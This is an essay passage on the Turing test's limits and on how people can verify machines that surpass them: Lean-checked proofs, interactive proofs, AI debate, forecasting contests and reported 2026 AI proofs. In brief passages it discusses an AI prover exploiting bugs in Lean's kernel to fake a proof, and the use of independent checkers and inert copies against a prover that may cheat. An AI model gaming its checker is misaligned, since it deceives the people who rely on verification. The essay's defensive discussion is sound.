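The obvious objection is the size of the table. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, with perhaps 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that stored one conversation in each atom could not hold even all the six-sentence conversations. Block also described a smaller table that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, this table still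 needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass, since a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, but it is much weaker against people who treat a pass as evidence. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argued on Turing's behalf that he needed only to claim that real machines that do well in the game think. No table the size of Block's will ever exist.

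Shieber turned the point into an argument for the test. He accepted that a pass cannot logically prove intelligence, but any machine that people can really build must be far too small to hold the table, so it must produce its replies in some other way. He also showed how quickly a sample of answers can establish a general ability. Suppose a machine can deal sensibly with no more than half of the questions that an interrogator might ask. If the interrogator chooses *k* questions at random, the chance that it deals sensibly with more than three quarters of them is less than

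e^(−k/16)

For 100 questions, this probability is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 questions it is about 1 in 10²⁷. But real interrogators don't choose their questions at random. If most of them make small talk, a pass is good evidence that the machine can make small talk.

McDermott thought even the table might be intelligent. Programmers might create it by starting with an intelligent program and computing all its replies in advance. He argued that people who dismiss the table think only of the simple lookup procedure and forget what the table contains.

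The size argument does rule out a table for the models that have passed so far. One of them, LLaMa-3.1-405B, consists of about 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to hold such a table. But Block also suggested a smaller machine, with a few stored conversations and a bag of tricks. It might do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and change the subject. He was thinking of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user said her father was frightened, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

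### The models that passed

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in a simplified game with only one witness, whom the interrogator had to classify as human or machine. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games at best, less often than the 66% in which they took real people for human.

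Jones and Bergen then ran the harder version with two witnesses. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) first announced the result, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) gave a fuller account with a longer experiment. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. A round lasted up to five minutes. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained, with a median of eight messages each.

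The researchers gave some models only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. For other models, they added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. They also delayed the machines' messages according to length, so that speed would not reveal which participants were machines.

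The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
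| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

A score near 50% could also mean that the interrogators were guessing, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators chose the real person over ELIZA about three times in four, which shows that they were not simply guessing. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than the real person.

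Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still could not reliably tell the person from either language model.

Other researchers have varied the design. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, in which each participant acted as judge and witness at once. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 models. The participants sometimes mistook models for people, but some signs of who was human remained.

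GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that it beat real people at seeming human, but the percentage doesn't measure intelligence. If it did, ELIZA would be slightly more intelligent than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 would have become twice as intelligent when it was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit those ideas better than a particular person does. The human witnesses weren't given a persona, and they might have done better with one.

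Turing's figure of 70% would be an even poorer measure. Participants from Prolific were right about 73% of the time against ELIZA, so a program from the 1960s came within about three points of fulfilling his prediction.

The interrogators' methods also had little to do with intellectual ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained which witness they chose as the human, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error. Some chose ELIZA because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they chose a witness for not knowing something.

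### Accepting the pass or dropping the test

Shieber wrote in 2007 that if a machine passed a full Turing test, refusing to call it intelligent would show "nothing but our orneriness". He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". Anyone who already shared their view and considers these experiments demanding enough should now say that some machines are intelligent.

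Passing the test does not justify the further claim that the machines have human-level intelligence. GPT-5 passed the 15-minute test even though it scored zero for long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison. Such a short chat with a stranger gives little opportunity to expose that weakness.

Others have stopped treating the test as a measure of intelligence, including the two researchers who ran it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", since machines already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. He and Jones had doubts before a machine won. In 2023, when their best machine had just failed, they mentioned the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" and found that interrogators relied mainly on style and on social and emotional traits.

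French made his objection 35 years before GPT-4.5 passed the test, and he repeated it in 2000 in *Peeking behind the screen*, where he called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric". The objection is a good reason not to use the test as a measure of intelligence in general, but it gives no reason to deny that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, because French agreed with Turing that any machine able to pass would be. His followers can only reply that this was not the rigorous test he had in mind. They would have a point, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators did not poll people the day before about words such as "Flugly".

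French's prediction that a machine would need to live as we do has held up less well. He did not foresee that a machine might learn human associations from an enormous amount of human writing. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify a model as a machine. They suggest this is because its training texts contain so much about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

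Block's objection applies when a machine passes the test. Someone who accepted it in 1981 can consistently say today that the models' replies do not settle whether the models are intelligent, and that we need to know how the models produce them. They can also cite Block's warning that judges may be too easy to fool. But since they cannot believe that the models look up whole conversations, they should say what they think the models do and why it falls short of intelligence.

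Someone can object to a particular contest and still accept the Turing test. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the first Loebner Prize competition, a public contest inspired by Turing's test, had no clear purpose and a design that prevented any useful outcome. He later defended the full test as a criterion of intelligence. Someone who thinks five minutes is too short, or that students are too inexperienced to judge, has reason to ask for a better experiment but not yet to abandon the test.

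Some people used to challenge engineers to build a machine that could pass for a person, and found fault with the test only after a machine passed it. Their objections may be correct, as may those of people who gave up chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue, but both groups should admit that they had expected machines to fail.

People therefore now dispute the test itself, much as the fifth premise predicts, but they no longer argue about whether a machine could pass for a human being in a short typed conversation. The imitation game was never suited to showing whether a machine can be more intelligent than its builders, because it rewards a machine for resembling people. The fifth premise is true only if every other test has an equally serious fault.

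## How people can recognise a machine that outdoes them

A better test than the imitation game would reward a machine for doing something people cannot do, but people may be unable to judge the performance. A beginner watching two chess grandmasters can't tell a deep move from a blunder. If a machine's reasoning were that far beyond its builders, they might have no way to tell its insights from nonsense.

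A beginner at chess can tell who won a game because she only needs to know the rules. Winning at chess is a checkable task, which means that someone can recognise a correct result even if she couldn't have produced it. If there are enough such tasks, people can find out that a machine has outdone them without following its reasoning.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In the seventeenth century Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not prime, but he did not find its factors. Frank Cole presented them to the American Mathematical Society in 1903:

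193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2⁶⁷ − 1

Cole reportedly said that his search for the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. A patient schoolchild can multiply them to check the result in a few minutes, without knowing how he found them.

A single win at a game may be luck, but luck rarely produces a long winning streak. If two players are equally good and we ignore draws, the chance that a particular player wins 20 games in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

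Mathematical proofs are harder to check because people usually write them for experts, who fill in the gaps. A formal proof leaves no gaps, because every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as the rule that "A" and "if A, then B" together give "B". Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, uses a small program called the kernel to check every step, which requires no information about why the step was worth taking.

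*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that arose when powerful AI models began to write very long proofs in Lean. The models had also become good at finding bugs, so one might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to, but people did find several bugs in 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging others to write independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its reliability. So people can guard against a prover that is cleverer than they are and may be trying to cheat.

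People need more than a correct result to show that a machine has outdone them. They also need evidence that they could not have produced the result themselves, and the best evidence is a record of serious attempts that failed. Finally, they need to know how much help the machine had.

### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

Suppose that Anna is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to her. Ben tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to him again. Ben then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If he does get 20 in a row right, Anna can be almost certain that the balls are different colours, even though she can't see the difference.

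Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The prover may have unlimited computing power, and it may lie. The checker can toss coins and ask questions, but her time is limited to some fixed power of the length of the problem. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can convince such a checker that the answer is yes when it is, but has only a tiny chance of doing so when the answer is no.

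PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory limited to a fixed power of the problem's length. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same, which is written IP = PSPACE. A quick checker can therefore verify the answer to any question in PSPACE, including many that she probably couldn't answer herself in billions of years.

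Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had devised. Suppose that a logical formula has 100 variables, each of which can be true or false, and that the checker wants to know how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations make it true. She can rewrite the formula as a polynomial g that equals 1 for those combinations and 0 for the others. The answer is then

C = Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀₀)

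where the sum runs over every way of setting each x to 0 or 1. She can't add up that many terms. She can question the prover instead, doing all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number p of about 10³¹.

1. The prover states C. It also states a polynomial s₁(x₁), which is supposed to be the sum of g over the other 99 variables.
2. The checker tests whether s₁(0) + s₁(1) = C. If the prover lied about C, it must also have lied about s₁ to pass this test.
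3. She picks a random number r₁ and asks the prover to defend s₁(r₁) as the value of the smaller sum in which x₁ = r₁.
4. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end there is no sum left, and the checker calculates g(r₁, …, r₁₀₀) herself.

A liar can escape detection only if one of its false polynomials agrees with the true one at the number she picked. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the chance of escaping is at most d/p in each round and 100d/p overall. If d is 10, that is about 10⁻²⁸.

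The prover doesn't always need unlimited time. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) is about provers that can work in less than exponential time on counting problems of this kind.

IP = PSPACE refutes the general principle that nobody can rationally trust an answer from something far more powerful than themselves. It is much less informative about minds. A prover could count the combinations by trying all of them, which takes enormous computing power but no intelligence. The checker also learns that the answer is right without learning why. And the result applies only to questions with an exact mathematical form, so it doesn't cover questions such as whether a country should raise its pension age.

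### Programs that beat their authors

Wiener cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program as a machine that had surpassed its designer. It was an early case in which anyone could check that a machine had outplayed a person. Samuel knew the rules and could see that he had lost. The program was still far weaker than the best human players. In 1966 it played four games against each of two leading players, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight.

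IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. The score is strong evidence that Deep Blue was better at chess than the people who programmed it, none of whom could have expected to score 3½ points against a world champion. It is weak evidence that Deep Blue was better than Kasparov, since the margin was only one game and Kasparov had won their match the year before.

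People reached these verdicts without having to settle what intelligence is, so the verdicts apply only to board games. In the autumn of 2026, machines produced checkable results in work that people had long considered among the most demanding that minds can do.

### Two hypotheses about speed

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method students learn takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists tried for decades to lower these exponents and managed only much smaller savings. Many came to assume that nobody could lower them, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

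Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The savings are tiny in practice. For a list of a million numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.011, so the first method would save about 1% before overheads. But the assumptions were that no saving of this kind was possible.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it produced the algorithm instead. The session ran to 16 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) with no human input. Anthropic then showed the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, two experts on fast matrix multiplication, which it adapts. They simplified and strengthened it and found further consequences. Claude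 later wrote a version of the main results that the proof checker Lean could check.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked was published by Arnold Schönhage in 1981, and the new algorithm modifies one by Don Coppersmith that dates from 1982, so the main ingredients had been available for decades.

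Six weeks after the discovery, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) built on it in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, giving a different algorithm for 3SUM and extending the refutation to related problems. A machine can therefore find something that people had missed but can fully understand once they see it.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Imagine a thousand clocks, each with a single hand that can point to any of 12 hours, and a list of rules that each say how far ahead of one hand another must be. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find, because setting one hand fixes every hand that the rules connect to it. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if a few rules have to fail. Under his conjecture, with enough positions on each clock, it is NP-hard even to tell a system in which 99% of the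 rules can hold from one in which no more than 1% can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that are thought to have none.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards one for as long as he had known her. Other specialists had been getting closer. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

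Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, and some of its citations irrelevant. She told Aaronson that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction. One of the best-qualified people in the world could not at first make sense of the argument, which is close to what the worry about lesser minds describes. She could still rely on the formal version. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it consists of 475 Lean files that cover the full statement and also prove from scratch the major earlier theorems the argument needs.

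People contributed those earlier theorems and chose the problem. The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI published that day. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

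The model also failed far more often than it succeeded. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. But these were open problems, which no one had yet solved, so the low success rate doesn't count in people's favour.

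The same analysis found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate four days after the release. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics, where people make such mistakes too. But a reader who cannot follow a proof has much better reason to trust it if Lean's kernel has accepted it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

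Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians tried for more than 160 years to prove it. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof on 20 November. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at dinner the evening before whether an AI proof was still several years away.

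Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no ordinary paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Volunteers took about a day to check it. As Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they had to establish four things:

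1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did con-leche and several other checkers in different programming languages.

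The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not affect them. Human judgement was needed mainly for the first step, and the statement is short enough for an expert to read carefully.

Torres reports that a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by a human author appeared online the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. The machine-checked proof was easier to verify, even though it was hundreds of times longer and the human author had written his for people to read.

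People played a larger part here than in the other results. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it with his own expertise, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. But it does let us compare Claude with one of the company's own mathematicians. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Some philosophers and mathematicians think an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is missing something. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

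This objection is partly reasonable. Mathematicians want explanations, so a list of mathematical tasks should include explaining, and Alpöge's code does that worse than a good lecturer. But the objection concerns what deserves the name "proof", and it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true or that people had failed to establish it. Machine proofs also don't have to stay obscure. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement, that human experts have already explained.

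### Forecasts that events can check

Forecasting is closer to ordinary judgement than mathematics is, and events eventually show who was right. Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a scoring rule has to reward honest ones. One common rule gives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, where q is the probability that the forecaster stated. If the forecaster believes that the true probability is p, the penalty he should expect is

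p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

A forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when the probability he states, q, equals the probability he believes, p. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 if he says so, and 0.25 if he exaggerates to 90%. A judge who knows nothing about the weather can add up the penalties at the end of the year.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. AI systems took the first two places in September 2026, the news agency AFP reported. No AI had won the contest before. People built these systems and wrote the questions, but the systems made the forecasts.

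Winning an open contest doesn't prove that a machine is better than everyone, because the best people may not have entered. Luck can also affect the result of a single contest more than it would a long record.

### Easy questions that machines get wrong

A machine that proves famous theorems may still fail at things a child can do. These failures may be only occasional, so a single test can easily miss them.

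Suppose a model has an independent 3% chance of error each time it answers an easy question. If an examiner asks each question once, the model will score about 97%. If she asks each question five times and gives credit only when all five answers are right, it will score about 86%, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. People also get easy questions wrong when they are tired or careless, so a fair comparison would ask them each question five times too.

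This kind of unreliability is even harder to detect with open problems in mathematics, because one success among many attempts is enough. For many jobs, the worst performance matters more than the best. For example, a driver who reads only 97% of road signs correctly is dangerous.

A model does not dominate its builders if they answer easy questions more reliably than it does, or if it lacks an ability they have, as GPT-5 lacked long-term memory. Whether it is more intelligent than they are then depends on how people weigh the tasks.

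### Judgement and long-range plans

Many questions that require intelligence have no answer that anyone can verify. Suppose a government asks a machine whether to raise the pension age. The effects will take 30 years to appear, and nobody will ever see what would have happened under the other choice. If the machine's advice differs from that of experienced officials, the officials can't tell whether its advice is better than theirs or mistaken.

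People can check some decisions of this kind when there are many of them. A company with 200 shops could let a machine plan the stock for 100 of them, chosen at random, and leave the rest to its managers. After a year the accounts would show which group did better, even if the managers never understood the machine's reasons. Patients similarly judge surgeons by how earlier patients fared. This doesn't work for decisions made only once, such as choosing a constitution.

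When a policy's full effects take decades to appear, a machine that recommends it can still make predictions that officials can check sooner. For example, it might predict that a higher pension age will raise employment among people in their sixties within three years. Good predictions are evidence of good judgement, but they don't show that the machine's aims are wise, or that its forecasts for the thirtieth year are as good as those for the third.

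In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way to judge answers that people can't check directly. Two equally capable machines argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which made the better case. This resembles an interactive proof, except that a rival machine, rather than random questions, is meant to expose false steps. It works only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute. That is plausible in mathematics, where one wrong line invalidates a proof, but in politics a skilled speaker can often defend a false claim for years.

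People can recognise superiority in mathematics and games much more easily than in judgement. This limits what they can learn from tests of machines, but the same difficulty arises in comparing people, and historians still disagree about which statesmen were wise.

### Rediscovering relativity

Judges might also struggle to recognise the next great scientific idea, since nobody can say beforehand what it will look like. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) suggest testing a machine on a great past discovery, by giving it everything that people knew before the discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery on its own.

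A committee would inspect the machine's training method for hidden bias before revealing which discovery it had chosen. If it had chosen special relativity, the machine would learn only from texts and data from before 1905. Historians would work out which questions had troubled Einstein before he knew the answer, and the committee would put them to the machine without suggesting that a solution exists. The machine could ask for the results of any experiment that people could have carried out at the time. It would pass if it produced a theory that was formally equivalent to Einstein's or included it.

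Benrimoh and colleagues restrict the test to physics and mathematics because in those fields judges can establish whether two theories are equivalent, even if they look very different. They exclude discoveries made by luck, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search, such as the periodic table.

They also think we would learn more from a pass than from a failure. A machine that passed would have matched one of the highest achievements of human thought, but a machine might fail just because it had too little to learn from. Far fewer texts existed in 1905 than today, and current systems learn best from enormous collections.

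People would disagree about which date to choose. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that relativity uses to relate moving observers, though he interpreted them differently. A machine given Lorentz's work would have less to discover than one given only texts up to 1890, and the judges would have to decide how much of the discovery was left.

Even a clear pass would show only that the machine had equalled Einstein. The machine's builders couldn't take the test for comparison, because they learned about relativity at school. Benrimoh and colleagues therefore propose a second stage, in which machines that passed would learn everything now known and work on unsolved problems. The mathematical results of 2026 look like an early version of that stage. An important difference is that people had already stated the conjectures the machines settled, whereas Einstein had to think of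 relativity himself.

### A test named in advance

In Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2024), the computer scientist Eric Holloway argued that a test could refute the idea of "true AI", meaning AI that thinks as humans do. He modelled the test on the work of the physicist John Bell, who derived a limit that any theory of a certain classical kind has to obey. Experiments then exceeded the limit, which refuted all such theories at once. Holloway reasoned that algorithms have limits too, and that if the human mind exceeds even one of them, it is not an algorithm and no computer program can reproduce it.

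He chose Turing's halting problem as the limit, and called anything that could solve it for every program a halting oracle. His evidence came from Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver sees a few coloured grids change according to an unstated rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. People solved about 85% of the puzzles, while the best program solved 30%, despite a million-dollar prize. Because each puzzle requires a new principle, Holloway thought a successful solver could be treated as a halting oracle, and concluded that the human mind is probably not an algorithm. He added that it remained to be seen how well the results would hold up.

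In December 2024 Chollet announced that o3, a model from OpenAI, had scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles that its developers had not seen. With about 170 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, slightly above the figure Holloway had given for people.

Since o3 is an algorithm, its score shows that a solver can do well at the puzzles without being a halting oracle. Holloway therefore can't infer from people's success that their minds are not algorithms. Even without o3's result, no score on a finite test, by people or machines, could show this, because a program that stored all the answers would score 100% without being able to determine whether even one other program halts.

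A defender of his view could point out that OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, and that the higher score took a very large amount of computing. Both are good reasons to want a new test, and Chollet's organisation released one, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles, but the leading models scored no more than a few per cent. By the end of that year the best scores were above 50%. When ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with unfamiliar games a few months later, every model failed again. But scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose so quickly that a low score at launch is poor evidence of what machines will score a year later, and even worse evidence of what they can never do.

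Holloway's test was still more useful than an argument with no test. He named the puzzles and the human score before machines did well, so anyone could see within months that his evidence no longer held. But he did not say what machine score would make him give up his conclusion. If he had written that a program scoring 85% would show that people don't need a halting oracle to solve the puzzles, o3's result would have settled that point by his own rule.
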